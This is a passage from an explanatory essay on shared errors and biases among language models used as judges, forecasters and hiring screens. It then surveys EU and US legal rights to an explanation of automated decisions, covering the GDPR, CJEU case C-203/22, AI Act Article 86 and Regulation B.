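This similarity affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test. Judges generally gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that this puts models better than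 the judge at a disadvantage, because the judge marks correct answers as wrong on questions it would get wrong itself.

The results are correlations, and the models are now several generations old. But the results fit the finding that models are much more easily misled by another model's faulty argument than by a typical human fallacy.

Forecasts seem to show even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chance of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.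 All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Spiro also looked for signs that ChatGPT's launch had moved people's forecasts closer to the models' forecasts and found no clear effect, though the study was too small to rule one out.

Shared errors matter most to someone who needs only one organisation to accept them. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. If all the employers used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would get no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random, the figure was still about 20 per cent.

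Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, and competent employers should all reject them. The harm is to applicants whom the models wrongly reject for the same reason. *Monocultural Biases (2026)* reports that shared biases also lead to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring. An applicant wrongly rejected in this way can't protect herself by applying elsewhere, so she has a stronger claim to know the reason and to challenge it.

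### What the law requires

The main European and American legal rules on explaining decisions mostly require a reason that a person can use and contest, rather than an account of how the system works.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worried that authorities might interpret such language as covering a network's internal workings. The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk.

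The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

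This is close to what Zerilli and colleagues wanted, since a counterfactual explanation can satisfy the rule. But the explanation also has to be true of the procedure the company used, not merely plausible. The Court linked the right to an explanation with the customer's right to express her view and contest an automated decision. She can't do either effectively without knowing what counted against her.

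Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection rule on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The organisation doesn't have to explain the network's calculations, and the article doesn't itself create a right to have the decision reconsidered.

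Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Such a delay would not change the date for Article 86, but the right could have little practical effect until those rules apply.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the official commentary lets a lender cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. An applicant can use such a notice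 to spot a mistake in her file, but she may not learn from it what to change.

The commentary also leaves lenders some choice about which reasons to give, because they may compare an applicant either with those who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for job history and 12 for debts. Applicants who only just passed averaged 20 and 18, so compared with them she lost more points on job history (10) than on debts (6). All applicants together averaged 14 and 20, so compared with them she lost more on debts (8) than on job history (4). As with Shapley values, both reasons are accurate, but the first explains why she scored below applicants who only just passed, and the second why she scored below the average applicant.

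The American rule applies to loan officers as well as to models. An officer who relies on her own judgement must give reasons that relate to the factors she actually reviewed in the applicant's file. The rule sets the same standard for both, in line with the parity argument, but it is easier to enforce against a machine because a regulator with access to the model can rerun its decisions.
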